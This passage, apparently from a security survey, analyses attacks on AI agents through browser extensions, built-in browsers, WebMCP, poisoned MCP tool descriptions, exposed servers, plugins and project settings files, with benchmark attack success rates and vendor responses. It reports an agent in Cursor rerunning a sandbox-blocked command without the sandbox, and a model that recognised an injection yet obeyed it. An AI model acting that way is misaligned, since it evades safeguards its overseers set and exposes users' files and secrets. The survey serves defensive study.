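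Other extensions in the same browser can alter what such an agent reads, and sometimes what it takes to be the user's request. The security company LayerX tested web-based assistants and, according to SecurityWeek, pointed out that the prompt box is usually part of the web page. Any extension that can run scripts on the page can therefore read the prompt or write one. In May, IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) described a similar problem, in which extensions with minimal permissions could send prompts to Claude's extension and reach the user's files and email. Two months later, Udinmwen's *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (2026) reported that a bypass still worked although Anthropic had received several warnings.

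Other agents are built into the browser. Perplexity designed its Comet browser around one, and Google, Microsoft and Opera have put AI assistants into Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon. A browser's maker can give its own agent abilities that an ordinary extension lacks, such as reading files on the user's disk. People can also install extensions in these browsers. An extension is allowed to change web pages, but it is not supposed to control the browser or its agent.

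In coding tools, by contrast, the agent's software contains the browser. The agent uses it to preview the web application it is building, read documentation or click through an interface (Cornelißen, 2026, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*). A page in such a browser is much closer to the agent, the command line and the user's files than a page in Chrome. The known weaknesses in these browsers involve the page itself or a file in the project, and don't require an extension.

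### One extension and five products

In September 2026, the company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which a single extension could take over AI features in five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), in all five, a component in the browser can see the screen and take actions, while the AI on the vendor's servers decides what it should do. The component accepts instructions only from one of the vendor's web pages, such as perplexity.ai for Comet.

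The products trusted whatever came from that page, and Forever's extension changed the page to give them orders. The attack works only if the extension is already running in the victim's browser. The extension needs two common permissions, to change web pages and to change the browser's network traffic. Ad blockers also ask to change web pages, so that request would not look unusual. The Hacker News gives conflicting accounts of whether the attack then needs one click from the user or none.

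| Product | What the extension could do | Fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files and the browser profile, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | Version 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, the browser profile and browsing history, take screenshots | None listed | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | Version 150.0.4078.48, 2 July 2026 | $5,000 |
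| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None listed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None listed | $600 |

Only the Chrome and Edge findings have CVE numbers. The evidence for the other three, and for the bounties, is Forever's own account. If each vendor did pay a bounty, that would suggest that each accepted the report. The demonstrations were research, and The Hacker News mentions no real attacks that used the method.

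In Chrome, the extension used the browser component's abilities without controlling the AI agent, so the model's judgement offered no protection. In the other four products, the extension controlled the agent. The severity score was 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. This difference is consistent with the table, which shows that the Chrome attack reached files, the camera and the microphone, while the Edge attack reached only the agent.

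### From a web session to another computer

Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an application whose agent can run commands on their computer. On 4 November 2026, Forever researcher Gal Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension could also use this feature.

Dispatch treated a logged-in session on claude.ai as proof that an instruction came from the user. An extension with permission to control that website could therefore send the desktop agent instructions as the user. The desktop application had to be signed in to the same Claude account, but it could be on a different computer. In Weizman's example, an employee signs in to a personal account on a work laptop, and a malicious extension in the employee's browser at home could then run code on that laptop.

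Dispatch did ask for approval, but its "Allow" buttons were on the web page, where the extension could click them. In the demonstration, Claude at first hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but went ahead after the extension reassured it, again in the user's name. The package then opened the computer's calculator, which showed harmlessly that the code had run. As in Anthropic's February exercise, the harmful instructions appeared to come from the user.

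Forever reported the weakness on 14 May. Anthropic acknowledged it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman's article, published after that date, still described the retirement as under way. He also claims that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but he left the details for a later article, so there is less evidence for this claim than for the attack demonstrated with Dispatch.

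### What an agent adds to a malicious extension

A malicious extension is dangerous even without an agent. Weizman concedes that it can read sensitive pages, steal information and act through the user's logged-in accounts, which he calls a serious compromise in itself. This raises the question of whether taking over the agent makes matters much worse.

In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, controlling the agent may not give an extension much new access. For these products, Forever lists control of the agent but not access to local files, the camera or browsing history. An extension with permission for only a few sites would still gain something, because the agent could visit other sites in the user's name. An extension that already had permission for every site would gain mainly convenience.

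The objection is much weaker for Chrome, Comet and Dispatch. Browsers confine extensions so that even a malicious one can't freely read the disk or start programs. But the hijacked components in Chrome and Comet could read local files, and Dispatch could run commands on a machine where the attacker had installed nothing. A company that banned unapproved extensions on all its laptops would still have been exposed through its employees' browsers at home.

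### Browsers inside coding tools

A week before the Dispatch article, Forever published findings on the browsers built into five coding tools. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that a standalone browser enforces: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser writes the address bar. Vendors had loosened their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview a local project or read an open tab. Forever found that each tool's browser failed to enforce one of the rules.

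| Tool | What a page or local file could do | Reported (2026) | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a command after the user pressed Enter | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, with no public advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | GitHub fixed it before Forever's report | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk | 10 September | Declined the report; no fix as of 29 October |
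| OpenAI Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | 27 July | Told The Register it was working on a fix; none as of 29 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | 23 July | Declined the report, then accepted a matching one from another company |

Cornelißen points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its reports are also advertising, but other companies support parts of this report. GitHub had found the Copilot problem independently, Cursor changed its product, and the security company Noma Security reported the Claude Desktop weakness a day after Forever did. By 30 October, Anthropic had not said whether it had fixed that weakness.

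The user had to open a hostile local page in the built-in browser before VS Code, Codex or Claude Desktop would expose files. In Forever's scenario, a developer asks the agent to set up an unfamiliar project, and the agent offers a link to a page in the project that looks like a dull financial report. One click on the link is enough to expose the files. VS Code and Claude Desktop had a check meant to confine local pages to their project folder, but it was incomplete, and Codex had no such check. On Forever's test machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out.

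Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, citing the trust prompt for project folders. This is somewhat reasonable, since a developer who trusts a project will often run its code, which could read the same files. But someone who agrees to open a folder may not expect a report stored in it to have access to the whole disk. Weizman told Zorz, without giving figures, that developers always click "Trust" because the tool is unusable otherwise, and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". Anthropic's acceptance of Noma's report is better evidence that the prompt did not settle the matter.

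Cursor's built-in browser let every web page put content straight into the agent's input. A page could show a harmless-looking button that hid an instruction for the agent, and the user then approved the resulting command by pressing one key. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent ran it again without the sandbox, which nothing on the page had told it to do. According to Forever, whether the attack works depends on the model.

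This case involves both an outside attacker and an agent that bypassed a safeguard on its own. A test of the sandbox alone would have recorded a successful block. A prompt injection test in an ordinary browser would not have included the channel that Cursor had opened to web pages.

The weakness in Copilot shows another way the harness can undermine a model's judgement. A hostile page could make the address bar show the address of GitHub's login page, and the agent received that false address too. Training a model to be wary of unfamiliar sites helps little if the harness gives it the wrong address.

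### Web pages that offer tools

A browser agent usually has to work out what a page can do from its text and buttons. WebMCP, which Chrome is testing in a public trial, lets a website offer the agent tools directly. For example, an airline's site could provide a tool for booking a seat, so the agent doesn't have to navigate the booking forms.

Google's guidance for people who build agents (Chrome for Developers, 2026) describes two routes for attack. A website's owner can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. An honest website can also pass on hostile text from someone else, for example when its tool returns user comments. Anyone who runs a site the agent visits can therefore reach the agent, and on some sites so can anyone who can post there.

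Google notes that this threat exists without WebMCP and that no model can guarantee safety by itself. It recommends limits outside the model, such as rejecting overly long tool responses, restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task and asking the user to confirm actions. It also suggests classifiers that scan for hostile instructions and a separate model that compares each planned action with the user's request.

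Some of the advice depends on the website being honest. Agents should assume that a tool can change something unless its description or label clearly says otherwise, but the website writes both. In companion guidance for websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends further labels for tools that return untrusted content or take consequential actions. These labels help when an honest site has hostile comments on it, but a malicious site can mislabel its tools.

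WebMCP differs from the extension attacks because the model still has to judge hostile content. A benchmark can test this, but it would need pages that offer tools. Attacks through tool descriptions did well in DTap, so a model's results on ordinary page text may overstate how well it resists attacks through tools. A website can also change its tools while the agent is working, which a check at the start of the visit would miss.

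### What browser-agent scores measure

Browser benchmarks usually put the hostile text on a web page and keep the user's request genuine. In the Dispatch demonstration, the extension wrote the request, and the harness presented it to the model as the user's. Even a model that always obeyed its user and ignored everyone else would have obeyed the extension.

Defences that rely on the user's request also don't help if an extension has forged that request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes one such defence, a classifier that compares each action with the original request. Google has another in Chrome, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions without seeing untrusted content.

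The published scores come from tests in which the agent reads hostile content. Anthropic describes the threat to browser agents as malicious instructions among the search results, documents and applications that an agent encounters. When it moved its Chrome extension, which is itself an agent, from research preview to beta, Anthropic tested it with attacks placed in what it read. The automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

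Later results are very strong. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's safety report on that model, gives an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement for Claude in Chrome says that, even without the extra classifiers, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in an evaluation first developed for the extension's pilot. In that evaluation, the models ran in the harness of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, so the result applies to the extension only to the extent that the two harnesses work alike.

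These scores are good evidence that recent Claude models resist instructions planted in web pages. They do not measure whether another extension can give the agent instructions as if it were the user, or whether a page in a coding tool's browser can read files on the disk.

Outside researchers have had more success with deployed products, even for hostile content. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that LayerX had got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs made five products act against their users with an ordinary email, calendar invitation or link, without requiring a click from the victims. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists Claude in Chrome among the five.

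Zenity's success and Anthropic's zero successes in 129 scenarios can both be correct. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers do not choose attacks at random, and they can keep looking for one that the scenarios left out.

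## MCP servers and plugins

An MCP server stays available to an agent for as long as the user keeps it installed, whereas the agent reads a web page only when it visits that page. Connections to MCP servers are common. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries. There are far fewer users than downloads, because one developer's automated builds may download a library many times.

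The tools have also become more powerful. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of about 177,000 tools. The survey found that the share of tools that could change things outside the agent, rather than only read them, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### From connection to result

The model never contacts an MCP server itself. A part of the harness called the client does that, and the harness decides how much of the server's reply the model sees. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the exchange goes like this:

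| Step | What happens | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The client and the server establish which protocol version and features they support | None of these details |
| List | The client asks for the server's tools | Each tool's name, description and parameters |
| Choose | The model proposes calling the weather tool for New York, and the harness decides whether to send the call | The user's question, together with the tool list |
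| Run | The server looks up the weather | Nothing |
| Return | The server sends back the temperature | The result |

Earlier versions of MCP required a handshake when a client connected to a server. The server then issued a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request, as Model Context Protocol explains in its preview of the July 2026 version. The July version removed the handshake and the identifier, and each request now carries the details that the handshake used to settle. Anthropic was still gradually adding support to Claude products at the release, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so agents may encounter both versions for some time.

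The protocol leaves most protection to the harness. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. This is only a recommendation, so a product that runs every call automatically still complies. The previous version, from Model Context Protocol (2025), also recommends checking results before the model reads them. One mandatory rule is that the client must treat labels describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

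### Four attack surfaces

Zhu and colleagues' six surfaces sort attacks on coding agents by what the adversary controls. Acharya and Gupta instead divide an MCP system into four parts that an attacker might target:

- The tool surface lies between the model and the tools. It includes descriptions, parameters and returned results.
- The transport surface is the channel between client and server, including the messages, any session and the encryption.
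- The server surface is the server program itself, with its login system, the data it can access and the other software it depends on.
- The composition surface appears when several servers, tools or agents work on the same task. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless, but together they can leak a file.

A model can defend against a hostile tool description by ignoring it, but it can do little about a server with a broken login system or a channel that somebody else can read.

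### Live servers on the open internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Padilla searched eleven sources, including MCP registries, code-hosting sites and internet scanners, for addresses that might belong to a server. Padilla then sent each address an opening request to see whether it replied in the protocol, and confirmed 640 live servers over four rounds in July 2026. Padilla tested 414 of them with a program that examined their tool lists, sent them requests and looked for signs of weakness in the responses. The tests left out attacks that might have overloaded a server.

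Padilla checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 weaknesses. Of these, 19 were public when Padilla wrote, and the other 49 were confidential to give maintainers time to fix them. In one public case, a document search tool passed the caller's text to its database unchecked, so anyone who could reach the server could alter the database query. The maintainer released a patch. Another server had a tool that fetched any web address a caller supplied, including addresses inside the cloud provider's network. The fix limited the tool to approved addresses.

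In these cases the attacker targets the server, whereas a prompt injection targets the agent. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also distinguishes ordinary software flaws from attacks on the model, but traces both to poor checking of the data that passes through tools. Server flaws still matter to the agent's user because whoever controls a server controls what it returns to the model.

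Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account. Some of these servers used fixed tokens or keys instead, so fewer than 91.8% were open to everyone. In one of the four rounds, Padilla counted the servers whose tools required no credential and found 106 among 464, or 23%. The tested sample leans towards open servers because Padilla excluded those that answered the opening request with an authentication error. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% had no authentication. The share of servers that are open is uncertain, but it is probably well below 91.8%.

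The 640 servers offered 687 tools that run shell commands without a login. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and parameters and sent them only harmless probes, so the count does not show how much damage each could do. Some may run inside a restricted container.

Padilla describes a study by Li and Gao that searched 67,057 registry entries for patterns without contacting any servers. That is about a hundred times the number of servers Padilla confirmed. A registry entry shows what a developer published, but not which version is running, what login the operator set up or how the server handles a malformed request. Requests to a running server revealed all three weaknesses that Padilla describes in detail.

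Registries and code repositories, though, include servers that people install on their own computers, which internet scans can't reach. Padilla acknowledges that these may be the majority. Scan results also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third round, 193 had disappeared three days later, perhaps because many were experiments on temporary hosting.

### From MCPTox to newer models

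Tool poisoning places instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The model may follow them without calling that tool. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, a benchmark for this attack, from the tool lists of 45 real servers, with 353 tools in total. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's real list, put the whole list in the model's input and gave the model an honest request. The attack succeeded if the model proposed using a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, for example by changing the recipient of the user's email.

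The August 2025 version of MCPTox has 1,348 test cases, though Acharya and Gupta give the number as 1,312. Across 20 model configurations, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of its valid responses.

These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The benchmark used real servers but measured only what the models proposed. The harmful calls never ran, so the benchmark could not show whether a permission request or a sandbox would have stopped them.

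Older benchmarks plant hostile text in tool results. Wang and colleagues also tried that text in tool descriptions, where it succeeded almost 0% of the time, even though the models were vulnerable to text written for descriptions. A tester who reuses old attacks in a new channel could easily conclude that a model is resistant when the attack was only poorly adapted.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models in July 2026 and let the tools run. They used 45 attack scenarios and 18 models, and connected the models through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. The agent had access to a legitimate server that provided tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server. They planted a secret in the working folder and recorded any request that reached the attacker's address.

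The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it varied enormously between models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Recent Claude models resisted the attacks well, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in only 2 of 465 trials. But the attacks used published techniques, which the models may have encountered in training, and the attacker did not adapt them to each model. A model's explanation also did not reliably predict what it would do. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then followed the injected instructions.

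Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more than 60% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the newer study. Much of the difference between the two studies must therefore come from how they tested, so the fall from 72.8% in MCPTox to 0.4% in the newer study is not a measure of progress. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so a model that used the tools badly could appear resistant.

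The success rate also depends on what counts as success. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's address in 255 trials, or 2.8% of those with a verdict. Most of the other successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which in the experiment recorded the call and sent nothing on. In a real attack, such a call would have given the attacker whatever it contained, so 2.8% probably underestimates the rate of theft. The 22.9% figure overestimates it, because it includes trials in which the agent only read a file it should have left alone.

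### Who checks the descriptions?

None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions for hostile instructions. In eight of them, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, about the same as the 25.3% with a direct connection. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. AG2's rate was 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the calls that would have sent data out. The model still produced the harmful calls, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice.

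The tests covered libraries but not finished products such as Claude Code, whose harness may add its own checks. Anthropic says tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork pass through software that can inspect results before they reach the model.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it. Microsoft, responding about AutoGen, a related framework, said its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software library said that protection against altered tools comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls."

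Each reply is reasonable on its own, since a library that rewrote descriptions might break legitimate tools, and nobody can expect a malicious server to announce its changes. But together the replies leave whoever builds the final product to guard against malicious descriptions and unannounced changes, and that developer may assume the library already does so.

A check in the library would help only partly. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner reads only the descriptions, so it can't detect an attack that arrives in a tool's results.

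### Tools that change after approval

A local tool runs on the user's computer. Anthropic points out that the user can read its code and pin it to one version so that it does not change unexpectedly. A remote tool runs on someone else's computer, and its operator can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises people to treat all others as untrusted and test them on fake data first.

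Local tools are less safe than remote ones in some respects. As Padilla notes, a local server runs under the user's identity and can access the same files as the user. A remote server receives only what the agent sends it, unless the user has also given it access to an account.

Many coding agents also accept plugins, which are packages that can combine MCP server settings with instructions for the model and other components. A company can review a plugin and pin its version, but Red Hat (2026) warns that a remote server that the plugin connects to can still change its behaviour. The plugin contains only the server's address, so the server's operator can change what it returns without changing any file the company reviewed.

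The protocol lets a server change its list of tools and recommends notifying clients that have asked for updates. Padilla's program checked for unannounced changes by requesting the list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool. That could catch a server that changes its list quickly, but not one that keeps the same list for a month before changing it.

Fixing a version also works only if the agent installs the version that somebody reviewed. In September 2026, the company Air Security disclosed a weakness, Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that plugin marketplaces record an identifier for the exact version they have reviewed. All four agents requested that version but accepted what they received without checking that it matched. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could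 therefore substitute other code without the user clicking anything.

Anthropic fixed the weakness in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. By 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository to get past the version lock. But the lock exists largely to protect users from people with that control, such as an owner who turns malicious or somebody who steals the owner's account. As with Cursor's installation links, training the model would not have helped.

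Users of Anthropic's Cowork also can't assume that its virtual machine confines local MCP servers. Cowork runs code in this virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, so that the code can reach only the folders the user has shared. Local MCP servers originally ran there too, but Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit inside it and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they relied on. Some also needed other programs on the user's computer, such as a database, and had to run outside anyway.

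For practical reasons, Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software that a user chooses to install, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. This arrangement matches Claude Desktop, but it means the virtual machine no longer confines these servers. The sandbox in Codex also does not cover tools from MCP servers.

### How far the benchmarks reach

Acharya and Gupta compared 23 types of attack with three benchmarks: MCPTox, MCP-SafetyBench and MCPSecBench. Counting the entries in their comparison by surface gives these figures:

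| Surface | Types of attack | At least partly covered | Fully covered by at least one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Composition | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Server | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Transport | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Some entries are questionable. For example, Acharya and Gupta credit MCPTox with full coverage of poisoned results, although Wang and colleagues planted its attacks only in descriptions. Acharya and Gupta's text also gives different totals from their table. With these errors corrected, the benchmarks would still cover the tool surface far better than the other surfaces.

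Evaluations increasingly cover the attack surface created when an agent uses several MCP servers together. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) notes that MCP Security Bench and MCP-SafetyBench include tasks with several servers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another benchmark, MCPBench, in which attacks that spread between servers succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% with other ways of connecting tools. Those figures come from 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence of current success rates.

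More recently, Shaikh and Montaruli found that a malicious server can cause an agent to misuse a benign server's tools. In 742 of their trials, the agent contacted the attacker's address, which it could do only through the benign server's web tools. Their setup had just two servers, and an attacker would have many more combinations to try against a user who had installed ten.

Padilla tested whether strangers could break into real servers but connected no agent to them, while the benchmarks connect an agent, usually to a server that is hostile from the start. The three benchmarks in the table include no attacks through a server's supply chain, the category closest to Plugin4Shell. Shaikh and Montaruli include attacks in which a tool changes after approval, but they report no separate success rate for these attacks, and each trial consisted of a single user request.

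No benchmark in the comparison tests the transport surface, and neither does the newer study. Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their servers on one computer over the same kind of local connection. Some of their scenarios have names such as "streaming injection", but these test only whether a model accepts a claim about streaming in a tool's description.

The July 2026 version of MCP also changes what a transport test would need to cover. One of the four transport attacks is the theft of a session identifier, which the new version no longer uses. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping cart, can instead return an identifier that the model includes in its later calls. The specification advises servers with a login system to check the caller's permission on each of those calls, because knowing the identifier should not be enough to get access. A benchmark built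 around the old sessions would miss a server that skips this check.

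## Files that trigger actions

Cursor can read its list of MCP servers, including the command that starts each one, from a file in the project. Anyone who can change that file may be able to choose a program that runs on the developer's computer. Most project files don't allow this. A file's effect depends on which program reads it, when, and what the user has agreed to by then.

### Text, settings and watched files

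| How a program uses the file | Who can write it | When it takes effect | Has the user consented by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads it as text | Anyone who contributes to the project, and the agent | When the agent reads it, if the model acts on it | Usually to work in the folder, but not to the contents |
| The harness loads it as settings | Anyone who contributes to the project, if the team shares its settings | When the harness starts | The user should have, but some products have acted too early |
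| A program watches it and reacts | Any person or program that can write to the folder, including the agent | Whenever it changes | Often only once, before the change |

A README and the standing instructions that many projects keep for agents are both ordinary text, and they have an effect only if the model acts on them. The agent doesn't have to choose to open the standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code loads some instruction files when a session begins and others during the session.

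Settings take effect without the model having to act on them. A team using Claude Code can store a settings file in its repository so that everyone who copies the project gets the same permissions and hooks. A hook is an action, often a command, that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work. Anthropic lists seven places to define a hook, and people can share five of them, such as a plugin or a project's settings.

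According to Anthropic, shared rules that let the agent act without asking take effect for each person only after they trust the folder, and a few settings never take effect from a repository file. Rules in a user's own local settings file skip the trust step because Anthropic considers that file "yours rather than the repository's". The exemption therefore depends on the file staying out of the shared project.

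A settings file can also be a watched file. Anthropic says that Claude Code watches its settings and reloads them after a change, so most edits, including edits to permissions, apply to a session already running. A developer can therefore adjust a rule without restarting, but another program can also change the rules in the middle of a task. Users can add a hook that logs or blocks such changes, and a company's administrators can block hooks that come from projects.

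### Project settings loaded before consent

In Anthropic's clearest example, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change. The repository contains a settings file with an attacker's hook. Claude Code read project settings while starting up, so the hook ran before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder.

Anthropic received reports of three such weaknesses between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the other two, Claude Code also processed input from the folder before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before it interprets the project's settings or runs anything in them.

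Anthropic's account has no CVE numbers, but two official records fit it. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) describes a fault in the startup trust dialog that let code in a project run before the user accepted the dialog. Exploiting it required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 1.0.111, and GitHub rated its severity 8.7 out of 10.

The second record, NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, dates from January 2026 and has a score of 5.3. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, so the project did not need to contain a command. Claude Code sent some requests before showing the trust prompt. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore receive the user's API key, a secret that gives access to a paid account. Anthropic fixed the weakness in version 2.0.65.

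This second case helps explain why Claude Code now delays interpreting the settings as well as running commands. Claude Code acted on a server address as soon as it had read it, even though an address looks like harmless data.

Neither fault involved a decision by the model, so a prompt injection test would miss both. A test that starts with a folder already marked as trusted would miss them too, because it begins after the moment when the user should have had a choice.

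### The Cursor report of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, the company Manifold Security published a similar weakness in Cursor's command-line agent. The weakness was in a feature meant to protect the developer's work by giving the agent a separate copy of the project. Cursor ran a setup step by default to prepare this copy. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, that step ran commands from a file in the repository before the user had answered the trust prompt. It also ran them outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly switched it on.

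Anyone who controlled a repository could use the weakness against a developer who copied the repository and started the agent with this feature. Manifold reported the weakness on 20 July. Three days later, Cursor released a version that ran the setup step only after the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and published no advisory. Manifold said the setup step still ran outside the sandbox in current versions.

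According to Manifold, Cursor's two reasons were that an attacker needed the user to copy or open a hostile repository, and that the report had not demonstrated a way past the trust prompt.

The first reason is partly valid, since developers who download a project often run its code anyway. But a person can review code without running it, and the trust prompt is supposed to let them decide. Manifold also pointed to an earlier Cursor weakness, CVE-2025-64109, in which a file from the repository started an attacker's server when the user opened the project. That weakness also required a hostile repository, yet it received a CVE number and a score of 8.8. Cursor released the new feature five months after fixing that weakness.

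The second reason is hard to reconcile with Cursor's own fix. If the setup command had already required the user's consent, Cursor would not have needed to move it behind the trust prompt.

Cursor's decision affects users and researchers as well as the label on the report. Cursor's July list of changes did not include the fixed version, so people who had not updated had little reason to do so quickly. Anyone who studied Cursor's weaknesses through its advisories would also miss this one. Public records therefore don't show every channel that a test should cover.

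### Tool settings that change later

Two official records from August 2025 concern Cursor's MCP settings file. In both, the harness acted on a change to the file that the user had not approved.

NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) reports that Cursor's agent needed approval to edit an existing file whose name began with a dot, as the names of settings files often do, but not to create one. If a project had no MCP settings file, an attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent create one, which could lead to the attacker's command running on the user's computer. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9.

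The detail about a file watcher comes from Aim Labs, which discovered the weakness, and is not in the NVD record. According to SecurityWeek, Aim Labs found that suggested edits to the settings file took effect immediately, before the user had accepted them.

The model therefore only had to follow the instruction planted in the text as far as writing a file. Cursor then ran the command. A model that would refuse to run a suspicious command might still create what looks like an ordinary settings file.

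An attacker could exploit the other weakness, CVE-2025-54136, without involving the model. Cursor asked the user to approve an MCP server once and did not ask again if the server's command changed, according to the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025). An attacker could let the user approve a harmless server and replace its command later. To do this, the attacker needed permission to change the shared project or some way to write files on the user's computer. Cursor fixed the weakness in version 1.3.

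Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported this second weakness to Cursor in July 2025. It found that the replaced command ran whenever the user opened the project or synchronised it with the shared repository. A developer could therefore trigger the attack by fetching a colleague's latest work, which many do every day.

GitHub scored the weakness 7.2 and NVD scored it 8.8. They agreed on the possible harm, but GitHub assumed the attacker needed extensive privileges, while NVD assumed ordinary ones were enough. NVD's assumption seems more realistic for a team in which every member can change the code. CISA listed no known exploitation in August 2025.

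The same question about later changes arises when a user trusts a whole folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reports that the security company sent to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a user who trusted a folder also trusted every later change to its files, whoever made it. All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a weakness, and Google called it intended.

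A practical argument for the vendors' position is that files in an active project change constantly, and a new prompt after each change would soon cause approval fatigue. But most changes don't affect which commands the harness runs. A product could prompt again only when the settings that control those commands change, as a phone does when an app requests a new permission.

Users may also misunderstand what they are accepting the first time. Adversa AI compared the trust dialogs of four command-line agents. Gemini CLI's dialog included a warning about the project's MCP servers and listed them by name. The dialog in Cursor's agent had a warning but no list, and those in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot mentioned only the folder. All four defaulted to trusting the folder. Even Gemini CLI's list can include only the servers that are in the project when the dialog appears.

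### Material that waits for a later session

Some hostile material takes effect only long after it arrives. Anthropic notes that a growing share of what its agents read persists between sessions, including memory, instruction files and the saved state of scheduled agents. If an attacker plants an instruction in any of these, the agent reads it again each time it starts.

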